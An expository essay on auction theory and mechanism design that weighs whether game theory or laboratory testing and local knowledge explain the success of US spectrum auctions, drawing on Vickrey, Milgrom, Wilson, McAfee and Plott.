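# Auction Theory and Mechanism Design as Sources of Real Strategic Advantage

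## Auctions, mechanism design and what counts as leverage

Auction theory is the branch of economics that studies how people bid under different rules of sale, who gets the goods, and at what price. It is part of game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others do. Mechanism design is the engineering side of game theory. A designer starts with a desired result, such as high revenue or allocating goods to those who value them most, and looks for rules that will produce it.

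Modern auction theory dates from 1961, when the Columbia economist William Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, treated bidding as a game with a calculable solution. According to Eric Maskin's *The Unity of Auction Theory* (2004), other economists largely ignored the article for some fifteen years, until game theory became established. Since 1994, governments have sold rights to radio frequencies in auctions that economists designed. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson proposed one such design, and Milgrom (2021), in *Auction Research Evolving*, puts worldwide sales under versions of it at more than $300 billion.

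### Games, equilibria and mechanisms

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, what each knows, and the payoff to each from every combination of actions. Vickrey modelled an auction as a parlour game. Each player draws a card from a deck whose make-up everyone knows, and the card shows what the prize is worth to that player alone. All players then write down bids without seeing anyone else's card, and the highest bidder wins the difference between their card and their bid. A strategy is a rule that assigns a bid to every card a player might draw.

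An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Vickrey took the idea from the mathematician John Nash. It is a prediction about players who have worked the game out or played it often enough to learn how the others bid. Whether real bidders fit that description is an empirical question.

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' bids or reports into an allocation and payments. In *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*, Robert Wilson (2021) credits this way of looking at markets to Leonid Hurwicz, who described equilibrium as a property of people's strategies as well as of prices and quantities. An auction is one kind of mechanism, and a scheme that assigns junior doctors to hospitals without money bids is another. Auctions suit the theory unusually well because their rules are explicit. Maskin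 points out that an economist who studies competition between firms has to guess what game they are playing, while an auction theorist can read the game in the terms of sale and is unsure only about how the bidders will behave.

### The four standard formats

Four auction formats are widely used for a single item. Paul Klemperer's survey *Auction Theory* (1999) describes them as follows.

| Format | How the sale runs | What the winner pays |
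|---|---|---|
| Ascending (English) | The price rises until one bidder remains | The price at which the last rival quit |
| Descending (Dutch, as in the Netherlands flower trade) | The price falls from a high start until somebody accepts it | The price at that moment |
| First-price sealed-bid | Each bidder hands in one secret bid and the highest wins | The winner's own bid |
| Second-price sealed-bid (Vickrey) | Each bidder hands in one secret bid and the highest wins | The second-highest bid |

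The four standard auction formats reduce to two. In a descending auction, a bidder learns nothing until the sale is over, so it can only choose in advance the price at which it will call out, which is the same decision as choosing a first-price sealed bid. The ascending auction resembles the second-price auction because the runner-up sets the price in both. These two are equivalent when bidders have private values, meaning that the item is worth a different amount to each bidder and each knows its own amount. With more than two bidders, they are no longer equivalent when the item has a common value, the same unknown amount to all, because bidders learn something about what the item is worth by watching rivals drop out.

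### Why honest bidding is best at the second price

Suppose an item is worth 100 to a bidder in a second-price auction with private values. If the bidder bids 100, it wins whenever the highest rival bid, *h*, is below 100, pays *h*, and gains 100 − *h*.

Suppose the bidder bids 80 instead. If *h* is below 80, it still wins and pays *h*, so the lower bid saves nothing. If *h* is above 100, it loses either way. The outcome changes only when *h* is between 80 and 100. At *h* = 90, for example, the bidder loses an item on which it would have made 10. Bidding 120 is no better, because it changes the outcome only when *h* is between 100 and 120, and the bidder then wins at a loss. At *h* = 110, for example, it pays 110 for something worth 100.

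In a second-price auction, a bidder can never do better by bidding something other than its true value, whatever its rivals bid. It therefore needs no opinion about its rivals, their wealth or their cunning. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting what it wants. Maskin traces this property to the fact that a winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays. Vickrey noted that under a third-price rule, bidders would do best to bid somewhat above their values, and how far above would depend on guesses about the other bidders.

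Vickrey saw a practical benefit as well, since firms could appraise the article for their own use without spending effort on assessing the market. He also saw that a dishonest seller could plant a late bid just under the top one, or that a corrupt agent could join the top bidder in bribing the runner-up, so that the price fell to the third-highest bid. The argument also assumes that bidders do not collude.

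### First-price bids and revenue equivalence

In a first-price auction, a bidder who offers its full value gains nothing by winning, so it has to bid below that value to profit. How far below depends on what its rivals do.

Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and one of them always bids half its value. If the other has value *v* and bids *b*, it wins when its rival's value is below 2*b*. This happens with probability 2*b*, so its average gain is (*v* − *b*) × 2*b*, which is largest at *b* = *v*/2. Bidding half is therefore the best reply to a rival who does the same, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid this way. With *N* bidders the fraction becomes (*N* − 1)/*N*, so ten bidders would each bid nine-tenths of their value.

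The seller earns 1/3 on average in either auction. When two bidders' values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the higher value averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. In the first-price auction, the winner pays half the higher value, which averages 1/3. In the second-price auction, both bidders bid their true values and the winner pays the lower value, which also averages 1/3.

Vickrey found that different auction formats can bring in the same average revenue, and around 1981 Roger Myerson, and separately John Riley and William Samuelson, proved this in general. Their revenue equivalence theorem applies when bidders are risk-neutral (they care only about their average gain in money) and their information is drawn independently from the same distribution. Under these conditions, any two mechanisms bring in the same average revenue if both always give the item to the bidder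 with the highest value and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects no gain from either.

Klemperer's proof relies on the fact that a bidder could copy the bids of another whose value is slightly lower. It would win as often and pay as much, but gain the extra value each time it won. A bidder's expected gain must therefore rise with its value at a rate equal to its probability of winning. Formats that pick the same winners thus give bidders the same expected gains and the seller the same expected revenue. In the two-bidder example, a bidder with value *v* wins with probability *v* and expects to gain *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values. The winner's value averages 2/3, of which the two bidders together keep 1/3 and the seller receives the other 1/3.

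For anyone who hopes to profit from auction theory this is an awkward result. Under the textbook conditions, a seller gains nothing on average by choosing cleverly among the four formats. (It can still gain from a well-chosen reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell.) The choice of format starts to pay when one of the conditions fails, and the direction depends on which:

- If bidders dislike risk, they shade less at the first price, and first-price auctions earn more.
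- If one bidder's optimism makes optimism among the others more likely, Milgrom and Robert Weber showed that ascending auctions earn at least as much as second-price ones, and second-price more than first-price.
- If bidders differ in kind, the answer can flip within a single example. Vickrey pitted a bidder with a value between 0 and 1 against one whose value everybody knew. The descending auction earned more when the known value was above about 0.43 and less when it was below.

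Milgrom calls the theorem's assumptions deeply unrealistic but defends them, arguing that a good simplification removes what hides the economic forces at work, provided that anyone who applies the result then adapts it to the particular market.

### The winner's curse

The oil in an offshore tract is worth roughly the same to every company bidding for it, but none of them knows how much there is. Suppose the true value is 100 and three companies' geologists estimate 80, 100 and 120. The estimates are right on average, but if each company bids its own estimate in a first-price auction, the one that estimated 120 wins and overpays by 20. This effect, called the winner's curse, can occur even if the winner's geologists are as good as anyone's, because the auction selects the highest estimate, which is usually too high.

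A company can avoid the winner's curse by bidding as though its own estimate were the highest, since its bid matters only if it wins. If an asset is worth 100 and three companies estimate its value at 80, 100 and 120, a first-price auction in which each bids 20 below its estimate leaves the winner paying 100 and only breaking even. To make money, it has to cut its bid further. Bidding one's estimate can also lose money in a second-price auction. With these three companies the winner would pay 100 and break even, but if two more joined with estimates of 90 and 110, it would pay 110. The right correction grows with the number of rivals and the spread of their estimates, and a company has to learn both from the industry.

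Wilson came across the winner's curse in a case study of offshore leases and published a first analysis in 1969. Two years later, Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the same effect in simulations, and Capen named it. Wilson consulted on bidding models for such leases during the 1970s. He remembers how imprecise the estimates were and that executives struggled to accept the problem, since they often cared more about "bidding to win" than about better valuations.

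### Designer's leverage, bidder's leverage and shared gains

Auction theory and mechanism design can give leverage both to the designer who sets the rules and to the bidders. The designer's leverage is any extra revenue, or progress towards some other aim, that comes from using the theory, while a bidder's is any gain from using it under rules that somebody else has set. Theorists have sold their services to both sides, and Maskin notes that those who helped design the sales of public assets have often advised the bidders in them too.

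In the two-bidder example, the seller loses whatever the bidders gain from leverage. If both bid their full values in a first-price auction, the seller collects 2/3 on average and the bidders get nothing. Once both learn to bid half their values, the seller averages 1/3 and each bidder 1/6. The same bidder wins in both cases, and the total is still 2/3.

Shared gains come from moving the item to someone who values it more. If a licence goes to a firm that can make 60 from it when another could have made 90, 30 is lost, and better rules could recover it for the seller and buyers to divide. Vickrey expected that his second-price rule would usually benefit both sides where it corrected such mistakes, though he found extreme cases in which one side lost. Maskin uses a theorem to show that resale may not correct them. When the owner and the would-be buyer each know only their own value, no voluntary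 trading scheme that runs without outside money can guarantee that the item ends up with the one who values it more.

All three quantities are differences between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so measuring them requires a counterfactual, and the answer can depend almost entirely on which one is used. Suppose one bidder in the example bids half its value, as the theory advises. If the other bidder would otherwise bid its full value, following the theory raises its profit from zero to 1/6 per auction. If it would otherwise bid 40 per cent of its value out of caution, without knowing the theory, it would already earn 0.16, and the theory would add less than 0.01.

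Revenue alone is therefore weak evidence of an auction's success. In *Spectrum Auctions* (2023), Geoffrey Myers, a former economist at the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that the UK raised £22.5 billion from its auction of 3G mobile licences in 2000 and £1.4 billion from a 2018 auction. He counts the smaller sale a success because he ranks an efficient allocation and strong competition among operators above revenue. An auction's apparent benefit also depends on what it is compared with. The United States gave out licences by lottery before it turned to auctions, and almost any auction would look very good against a lottery. A sophisticated auction might show little or no gain over a plain one run by sensible officials.

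An observer also cannot look up who valued a licence most. Wilson stresses that bids are visible but the information and beliefs behind them are not. Researchers therefore run laboratory experiments, compare live sales under different rules, or use structural models, which assume that bidders follow the theory and work backwards from bids to values. In the two-bidder example, a bid of 0.3 would imply a value of 0.6. That inference assumes the bidder knew to bid half their value, which is a problem when the question is whether bidders use the theory at all.

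Opinions differ on how much the theory contributed. One view gives it the main credit. Announcing the Nobel award to Milgrom and Wilson in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences said their discoveries "have benefitted sellers, buyers and taxpayers around the world". Another view credits testing and local knowledge. Klemperer (2002) judged most of the advanced literature much less useful for actual design than attention to pitfalls such as collusion and too few bidders, and Milgrom himself concedes that the 1994 design had no deep theory behind it at first. A third view is that the theory mattered little, or mainly served the companies that paid for it. Wilson and Milgrom entered the American debate as consultants to Pacific Bell, a telephone company that wanted to win licences. The dispute also matters to designers of restricted AI, who limit their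 systems to subjects such as mathematics and keep them from learning about people. If theorems alone confer an advantage over human bidders and sellers, that limit protects less than it appears to.

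## The case that theory did the work: US spectrum auctions

Economists who give most of the credit to auction theory point first to the radio licence auctions that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, began in July 1994. John McMillan advised the FCC on the rules, while Preston McAfee, Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson advised companies that planned to bid. *Selling Spectrum Rights* (McMillan, 1994) presents the design as a case study in applying economic theory. The four economists argue that earlier auctions went wrong for reasons a theorist could have foreseen, and that the FCC's went well because its rules addressed each of them.

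### Hearings, lotteries and the 1993 law

Ronald Coase proposed a market in radio frequencies in 1959, but he did not suggest how to run it, as Brock notes in *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform*. The FCC went on holding comparative hearings, in which lawyers for rival applicants each argued that their client would serve the public best. These hearings could take years. When mobile telephones arrived in the early 1980s, hundreds of firms applied to serve small areas, and in 1982 Congress let the FCC choose the winners by lottery.

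Nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences followed. In *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (Technology Policy Institute, 2024), a public conversation with the FCC economist Evan Kwerel, Milgrom recalls that a dentist or a flight attendant could apply on the same terms as a telephone company. Many winners had no plan to run a network and sold their licences. McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie report in *The Greatest Auction in History* that ownership was still fragmented twelve years later, with gaps in roaming agreements.

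In August 1993, Congress told the FCC to begin auctioning spectrum within a year. The law put efficient use of the spectrum first and revenue second. The FCC had never run an auction, so Kwerel read the academic literature and drafted a proposal that cited theorists. The telephone companies could not understand the proposal, so they called the theorists it cited.

Coase needed no game theory to argue for selling licences, so the theorists' case requires comparing their auctions with auctions that other people designed, not with lotteries.

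### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand held its first spectrum auctions in 1990. On the advice of the consulting firm NERA, the government used Vickrey's second-price sealed bids, with a separate tender for each licence, all at the same time and with no reserve price. Milgrom (2004), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, reproduces the results for seven nearly identical television licences:

| Winner | Lots won | Winning bid per lot (NZ$ thousand) | Price paid per lot (NZ$ thousand) |
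|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Network TV | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | between 1,121 and 2,371 | 401 |
| United Christian Broadcast | 7 | 685 | 401 |
| BCL | 4 | 255 | 200 |
| Totalisator Agency Board | 6 | 401 | 100 |

The Totalisator Agency Board bid NZ$401,000 on each of six lots and won only one. It skipped lot 4, where the same bid would have won. The winners bid a total of NZ$9.4 million and paid NZ$2.3 million.

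Other lots caused more embarrassment. Milgrom quotes McMillan's 1994 account, in which one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The second case is probably the nationwide cellular right listed at NZ$5,000 in *Radio Frequency Tender 2*, a table of results from the government's Radio Spectrum Management. According to the table, the right went out to tender again in 1993 after court action. Consultants had projected revenue of NZ$250 million, but according to Milgrom, the government received NZ$36 million.

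This is awkward evidence for the theorists, since New Zealand had used a theorist's auction. But the consultants had applied Vickrey's proof that honest bidding is best to a market that didn't meet its conditions. The proof covers one item, or several whose values to a bidder don't depend on each other. A broadcaster that wanted one of seven interchangeable licences had no safe bid. If it bid on all seven, it might win several, and if it bid on one, it might pick the licence that everyone else had picked.

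The cost of the mistake is also uncertain. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that the country's cellular prices were very similar to those in the later American auctions after adjusting for demographic differences. The low second bids may therefore have looked worse than they were, at least for the cellular rights.

Australia sold satellite television licences by sealed bid and asked for no deposits. Bidders each submitted many bids and then withdrew the high ones. McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* cites McMillan's figures, in which the price of one licence fell from A$212 million to A$117 million and another from A$177 million to A$77 million. A deposit or a withdrawal penalty would have discouraged this, and an official could think of either without knowing game theory.

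### The 1994 rules

The FCC adopted a simultaneous ascending auction, in which it sold many licences at once through rounds of rising bids. Milgrom and Wilson had proposed one version and McAfee a similar one.

Selling all the licences at once was controversial, and most of the economists in the debate at first wanted to sell them one at a time. But a firm that wanted a national network would then have had to bid for Chicago before knowing what New York would cost. If two licences are worth 1 each to a firm separately and 3 together, it might pay 2 for the first, hoping to get the second for 1. Once it owns the first, the second adds 2 to the value of what it has, so it will pay up to 2 more and can end up paying 4 for a pair worth 3. This is the exposure problem, the risk of winning only part of a package after bidding more than that part is worth alone.

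Sequential sales had also produced uneven prices. When RCA auctioned seven similar satellite transponders in 1981, the first went for $14.4 million and the sixth for $10.7 million. One buyer sued, and the FCC annulled the sale. Supporters of sequential sales could not agree on the order in which to sell the licences, because every order favoured the firms that cared most about the later ones.

Bidding in rounds gave firms time to react. In each round they bid without seeing each other's offers, and then the FCC published the highest bid on each licence and the minimum for the next round. Theory favoured open bidding over a single sealed bid for two reasons. First, Milgrom and Weber found that watching rivals eases the winner's curse and raises bids. Second, a sealed-bid auction can have the wrong winner, because the strongest firm faces weaker competition than its rivals do. It therefore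 bids further below its own valuation and sometimes loses a licence that it values more than any rival does.

Milgrom and Wilson designed the stopping rule to fix a flaw that Milgrom had noticed at charity auctions, where guests write bids on sheets of paper until a fixed deadline. Clever guests wait until the last few seconds, when nobody has time to respond. Under the Milgrom-Wilson rule, every licence stays open until a round passes with no new bid on any of them. McAfee had suggested closing each licence separately after a few quiet rounds, but a firm might then have had to give up its first choice early or lose the chance to bid on its second.

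With no deadline, bidders have another reason to wait, because each would like the others to reveal their prices first. If everyone waits, the auction can't proceed. Milgrom's answer was the activity rule. A firm pays a deposit for the right to bid on a certain quantity of licences, and loses part of that right if it isn't active on a large enough share of them. A firm is active on a licence if it holds the highest bid or makes a new one. McAfee and colleagues explain why the FCC raised the required share in stages, from 33 to 67 to 100 per cent. At 33 per cent, bidding can stall while firms still want about three times as many licences as there are. Requiring 100 per cent from the start would make it hard for a firm to move from one group of licences to another.

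Milgrom argued that large bid increments cause little loss, while halving the increment roughly doubles the length of the auction. A 10 per cent increment can give the licence to the wrong firm only if the two highest values are within about 10 per cent of each other, and even then the loss is at most 10 per cent. The average loss therefore shrinks with the square of the increment and is around 1 per cent. Most of the economists agreed, but the FCC and the companies remained wary, and the FCC instead varied the increment with the amount of competition.

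A firm could withdraw a winning bid, but it owed the difference if the licence later sold for less. A firm that withdrew a bid of 50 would owe 8 if the licence then sold for 42, and nothing if it sold for 55. The penalty made Australian-style bluffing expensive but still let a firm withdraw if it could not win the rest of its package.

Some of the staff thought the scheme was too complicated to run. Milgrom paid a research assistant to program it in spreadsheets, because his client would not pay for the work, and gave Kwerel the disk.

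Only the case for open bidding relied on a published theorem. The designers arrived at the other rules by asking how a self-interested bidder would exploit each draft, which is game-theoretic reasoning without much mathematics. McAfee and colleagues describe their contribution in similar terms: "Theory, then, is a guide, not a destination."

### Why not the Vickrey auction

Vickrey's auction can be extended to packages of licences. Every bidder reports its value for each combination, the seller accepts the bids with the highest total, and each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total value the others get. If values are private, honest reporting is still each bidder's best strategy, and it leads to an efficient allocation.

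The problem is that the winners can pay far less in total than a losing firm offered. Suppose one firm offers 10 for licences A and B together, a second offers 9 for A alone and a third offers 9 for B alone. The two small firms win, since 18 is more than 10. Without the second firm, the best total would be the package bid of 10. With it, the others get 9, the value of B to the third firm. The second firm therefore pays the difference, 10 − 9 = 1, and so does the third. The seller collects 2 for the two licences, although the first firm offered 10.

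Small firms can also collude. If two small firms each valued one licence at 4, their honest bids would lose to the package bid of 10. If both bid 9 instead, each would win a licence at a price of 1 and gain 3. The licences would then go to two firms that value them at 8 in total, instead of the one that values them at 10. A single firm could do the same by registering under two names. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), in its scientific background to the Nobel award, works through similar cases that go back to a 1997 report to the FCC.

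That report came three years after the first sale. In 1994 the FCC had more practical reasons to refuse package bids of any kind. A hundred licences can form 2<sup>100</sup> packages, too many to list. Small bidders might also fail to coordinate, even when winners pay what they bid. Suppose a package bid stands at 10 and two small firms each bid 4 for licences they value at 6. They should win, but each would rather let the other add the missing 2, so both may lose.

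Later theory dealt with part of this problem. Milgrom and Robert Day studied auctions in which the winners together must pay at least as much as any losing group offered. In the example above, the two small firms would pay 10 between them. Britain first used an auction with package bids and prices of this kind in 2008, and many other countries followed.

### Milgrom's substitutes theorem

Milgrom published a theorem about the FCC's design in 2000. It requires that the licences be substitutes for every bidder, so that a rise in the price of some never makes a firm want fewer of the others. It also requires straightforward bidding, meaning that in each round a firm bids for the licences that would earn it most at current prices and ignores its own effect on those prices.

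If both conditions hold, the auction ends close to a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which each firm has exactly the licences it would choose and none are left over. How close depends on the bid increment. Milgrom showed that the outcome is an exact equilibrium for a market in which some of the firms' values are lower than their true values by at most one increment.

Because the licences are substitutes, a firm with the highest bid on a Boston licence still wants it when prices rise elsewhere, so no firm gets stuck with a licence it no longer wants. When bidding stops, no firm wants another licence at the next minimum price, or it would have bid. Every firm therefore holds roughly what it would choose at the final prices. Reassigning the licences could not raise their total value by much, because a firm that stood to gain more than the price difference would already have bid for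 the other licences.

The conclusion can fail if the licences are not substitutes. McAfee gives the example of two identical firms bidding for three identical licences. To each firm, one licence is worth 1, two are worth 4 and a third adds nothing. The efficient allocation gives two licences to one firm and one to the other. At any price below 2 per licence, each firm wants two, so total demand is four. Above 2, neither wants any. Total demand is not exactly three at any single price, and the firm left with one licence may have paid nearly 2 for something worth 1.

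It can also fail if a bidder is large enough to affect prices. Suppose there are two identical licences. A large firm values each at 10, and a small firm wants only one and values it at 6. To win both, the large firm must bid the price of each up to 6, for a profit of 20 − 12 = 8. If it settles for one and lets the small firm have the other, the bidding stops near zero and its profit is nearly 10. The small firm then wins a licence that the large firm values more. Economists call this demand reduction, and it is profitable here even though the licences are not complements.

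The FCC's choice of licences brought its main early sale closer to the theorem's conditions. The regions were large, so bidders had less need to combine them. The FCC offered two licences in each region and barred firms from buying both, so a firm had to treat those two as substitutes. Exposure can be manageable even when bidders need to combine licences, as Milgrom found when he advised a bidder in 2006.

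### Results of the early sales

The first auction opened on 25 July 1994 with ten nationwide licences for paging services. The five largest sold for exactly $80 million each, three smaller ones for between $47.0 million and $47.5 million, and the last two for $37 million and $38 million. These prices were much more even than those in New Zealand's television sale, where one buyer paid four times as much as another for a similar licence. In the second paging auction, with six frequency bands in each of five regions, bidders assembled complete national sets in four of the bands. Prices were less even, with four licences of the same size in the South selling for between $8.0 million and $11.8 million after discounts for favoured bidders.

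The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences puts total revenue at about $20 billion, twice the forecast. In October 1993 the chairman of the telephone company MCI had ridiculed the government for expecting $10 billion. The Academy dates the whole sum to 1994, but the ten licences in the first auction brought in only $617 million, and McAfee attributes more than $15 billion to the later mobile-telephone auctions. Some of the money had been promised but not yet paid, because the FCC let favoured small firms pay in instalments until 1997.

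Similar prices for similar licences show that firms could compare licences and switch between them, as the designers intended, but not that the licences went to the right firms. In the demand-reduction example, both licences sell for the same low price, yet one goes to the wrong bidder.

High revenue is also ambiguous evidence. McAfee and colleagues treat it as a sign that bidders with high values were winning, but they acknowledge that a monopolist earns more by selling less than the efficient amount. Revenue can exceed a forecast simply because demand has grown, and Crandall's comparison suggests that New Zealand's much-criticised format brought in similar prices for cellular rights. A low number of resales would not show that licences went to the right owners either, because private bargaining can fail to move a misallocated licence.

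Nobody ran the same sale under simpler rules at the same time. According to the FCC, it began selling interactive television licences by oral outcry on 28 July 1994, three days after the first paging auction opened. Those licences were for a different service, so comparing the two sales gives little evidence about the rules. The early auctions are good evidence that the design was workable and that bidders could assemble sensible packages under it, but weaker evidence of how much better it was than a simpler open auction.

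### Buying back television channels

The incentive auction of 2016–17 makes a stronger case, because it is hard to name a simpler auction that could have done the same job. Demand for mobile data had grown rapidly after the iPhone appeared in 2007, while many viewers had moved from broadcast television to cable, satellite and the internet. The FCC wanted to buy out some television stations, move the rest into fewer channels and sell the freed frequencies to mobile companies. It had to clear the same channels across the whole country, and it did not know in advance how many stations would sell.

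There were about 2,400 stations. Two stations could not share a channel if the interference would spoil reception for more than 0.5 per cent of either one's audience, which ruled out about 130,000 pairs. Deciding whether a given set of stations fits into a given set of channels is a version of the graph-colouring problem, which involves colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Every known method can take impractically long on large cases. Finding the cheapest set of stations to buy is harder still, and a Vickrey auction cannot set its prices without solving that problem.

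Milgrom and his colleagues used a descending clock instead. The FCC opened with a high offer to each station and lowered the offers round by round. A station could accept the new offer or leave the auction for good. If it left, it kept its licence and the FCC had to find it a channel. Before the FCC lowered an offer, software checked whether that station would still fit alongside those that had already left. If it would not, its offer stopped falling and the FCC had to buy it. The offer also stayed the same if the software couldn't find an answer in time.

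Suppose three stations all interfere with one another and only two channels remain. Their owners value them at 30, 50 and 70, and the FCC's offers start at 100 and fall. When the price drops below 70, the third owner leaves the auction and takes a channel. When it drops below 50, the second owner leaves and takes the other. No channel is left for the first station, so the FCC buys it for about 50. The auction has bought the least valuable station at a price set by the next least valuable, which mirrors Vickrey's second-price rule.

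An owner only had to accept offers above its station's value and leave when they fell below it. The owner did not have to understand the software or guess what other stations would do. The designers also proved that no group of owners could coordinate their bids to make every member better off.

This theory depended on fast computing. Each check had to take no more than a minute, but at first the typical check took over five. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, led a team that spent years tuning algorithms on simulated versions of the problem. In the Technology Policy Institute's conversation, Milgrom says that they cut the median time to a seventh of a second and that his design relied on their success.

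The FCC paid broadcasters $10.1 billion for 14 channels and sold 70 MHz of mobile licences for $19.8 billion, which left a surplus of just under $10 billion. Milgrom and his colleagues later simulated alternatives and found the design was highly efficient and that broadcasters received much less than they would have in a Vickrey auction. However, they were judging their own work, and they inferred the stations' values from bids in the auction itself.

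The FCC sold the freed frequencies in an ascending clock auction. It named a price for a standard block of spectrum in each area, firms stated how many blocks they wanted at that price, and the price rose until demand no longer exceeded supply. A later stage assigned specific frequencies to the winning firms. The FCC also used ascending clocks in its mobile-spectrum auctions from 2020 to 2022, with activity rules based on the one Milgrom devised for the 1994 auctions. The 2020 to 2022 auctions did not allow package bids, so bidders still faced the exposure problem.

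## The case that testing and local knowledge did the work

The economists who ran trial auctions for the FCC explain its success differently. Charles Plott, an experimental economist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), worked on the project from autumn 1993 to autumn 1994. *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott 1997) describes using experiments to compare broad rules, develop the software and help manage the first sales. The philosophers of science Francesco Guala, Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott later drew on his work to argue that theory alone could not have produced a working auction. Klemperer, himself a theorist, also doubts that advanced theory deserves the credit, because he thinks a sale's success depends mainly on how many bidders take part and whether they collude.

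### What the models left open

In 1994 nobody had a model of the auction that the FCC was about to run, and Milgrom's theorem about the design came six years later. Alexandrova and Northcott (2009) point out in *Progress in Economics* that theorists had models of parts of it, most of which dealt with a single item and perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets. The FCC planned to sell hundreds of licences, under rules that filled more than 130 pages, to firms that had never bid for spectrum before. Economists can sometimes relax an unrealistic assumption and check whether the result still holds, but here nobody knew how to solve the more realistic model.

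The partial models also supported conflicting designs. Open bidding reduces the winner's curse, but it also makes collusion easier, because firms that have agreed to hold back can see at once if one of them breaks the agreement. Which effect is larger depends on the bidders. Package bids help if licences are worth much more together than apart. If they are worth only a little more, the coordination problem among small firms can outweigh the benefit. Only the telephone companies knew how much more the licences were worth together, and they kept it secret. McMillan called the choice of open bidding a judgement call and, according to Alexandrova and Northcott, did not explain its basis in any detail.

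These gaps left room for lobbying. Plott recalls that firms hired consultants and promoted whichever rules suited them. The FCC hired McMillan partly to sort through the resulting advice, and his 1994 article grew out of his report to the agency. Alexandrova and Northcott suggest that the article may therefore have been partly public relations, meant to show that the FCC had weighed the competing arguments. That is a reason to be cautious about using it as evidence of what theory contributed. Still, the designers knew which effects to weigh because theorists had identified them, and Alexandrova and Northcott call this no small contribution.

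### Plott's test beds

In Plott's trial auctions, each student received a piece of paper stating what a licence was worth to them. Students in such experiments earn money in proportion to the gap between this value and the price they pay, so they have a reason to bid seriously. The experimenter assigns the values, so he can check whether each licence went to the student who valued it most, which a regulator cannot do with real firms.

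Some trials used an auction in which the price rose continuously and bidders dropped out until one was left. A bidder with a private value should drop out when the price reaches that value, for the same reason that bidding one's true value is best in a second-price auction. But students tended to stay in to make a rival pay more. If a student with a value of 60 stays in until 90 and the rival outlasts them, the rival pays 90 instead of 60 and the student loses nothing. But if the rival drops out at 80, the student must pay 80 for something worth 60.

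The resulting price bubbles were larger when students could see that their rivals were still bidding. Plott knew of no theory that explained this, since a student who only expected the rivals to stay could have behaved the same way. The information was also hard to hide, because when bidders sit in one room, the click of a key or the blink of a screen can reveal that somebody has quit.

The effect of one rule also depended on the others. Milgrom argued for large bid increments by considering the increment alone, but large increments could do more damage when combined with the activity rule. A bidder who sat out a round because the next minimum bid was too high also lost part of the right to bid later, so some bidders left the auction too early. Plott concluded that he had to test each set of rules as a whole and retest it after any significant change in the software or the setting.

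Caltech undergraduates first tested the software by bidding against each other on the FCC's own system. Plott's team then paid the same students to try to derail the auction, for instance by withdrawing a bid and then bidding again, and to keep diaries of the experience. Finally, a separate program repeated the FCC program's calculations on the bids from the trials, so that any discrepancy would expose an error.

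The trials had practical results. Nadin (2008) reports in *Auctioning off the FCC's Crown Jewels*, an article in Caltech's own magazine, that Plott found flaws in the bidding software shortly before the first sale and gave the FCC a manual backup system he had built with an undergraduate, Antonio Rangel. Plott also sat on a committee that advised the FCC during the sale on how fast to run it. His trials had shown that the interval between rounds made little difference to efficiency, so the committee could change it safely.

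The FCC continued to test its auctions with paid participants. In a trial at the University of Arizona in August 2000, graduate students earned money for finding defects in the program as well as for buying licences below their assigned values, according to the FCC's *Auction Test Data*. Cybernomics, the contractor, wrote a second program to recalculate the winning bids.

Guala (2007), in *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics*, distinguishes two kinds of experimenter. Testers look for cases in which people violate the theory, and they find many. Builders look for rules and surroundings that would make people behave as the designer wants. Plott was a builder who wanted a successful sale and was content to use a theorist's design if it worked.

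The experimenters also tried to show that the real auction was efficient. Beforehand they ran laboratory auctions that resembled it as closely as possible, and afterwards they found that prices in the two had moved in similar ways. Because the laboratory prices were efficient, they argued that the real ones were too. This argument is weaker than the laboratory result, because the experimenters had to guess what the licences were worth to the firms, and demand reduction could have kept the real prices uniform without the licences going to the firms that valued them most.

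The trials also did not determine the whole design. They began after the FCC had decided what to sell and when, and by the later trials it had also settled on open bidding without package bids. The trials are strong evidence that details could have ruined the auction, but weaker evidence about who deserves credit for its main features.

### Models as open formulas

Alexandrova and Northcott use this history to argue for a general account of economic models. In logic, an open formula is an expression with a variable left blank, such as "*x* is even", which is neither true nor false until *x* stands for a particular number. On their account, an auction model is a similar template, which says that in a situation with some set of characteristics, a feature *F* causes a behaviour *B*. For example, nobody can say whether "first-price auctions cause bids below true values, under conditions…" is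 true until somebody fills in the conditions.

Filling them in takes three stages. The designer first picks a cause and an effect from the model, then proposes conditions under which the cause produces the effect. These conditions need not be the model's own assumptions, many of which exist only to make the mathematics solvable. Finally, the designer finds or builds a real setting where the cause does produce the effect.

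Milgrom and Weber's result on open bidding shows why the last stage matters. They proved it for a single item. No model existed at the time for licences that were worth more together, and Plott took no position on whether the result still held. The designers also used activity rules and flexible minimum increments, which pushed hesitant firms to bid. The experiments confirmed that the whole arrangement, with these rules running on this software, produced a quick and efficient sale. Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that the auction's success gives no empirical support to any of the separate models.

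They contrast this with the view, which they associate with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, that a model isolates a stable tendency. On that view, a designer can predict an auction's outcome by adding the tendencies of its parts, much as an engineer adds forces. Plott's results count against this view, because a rule that helped in one arrangement could do harm in another.

None of this shows that theory was dispensable. Alexandrova and Northcott themselves call it necessary but not sufficient, and compare auction design to motor racing, where every Formula One team knows the same physics and the teams with the largest testing budgets usually win. Testing separates the winners from the losers because all the teams already have the physics, but a team without it couldn't compete.

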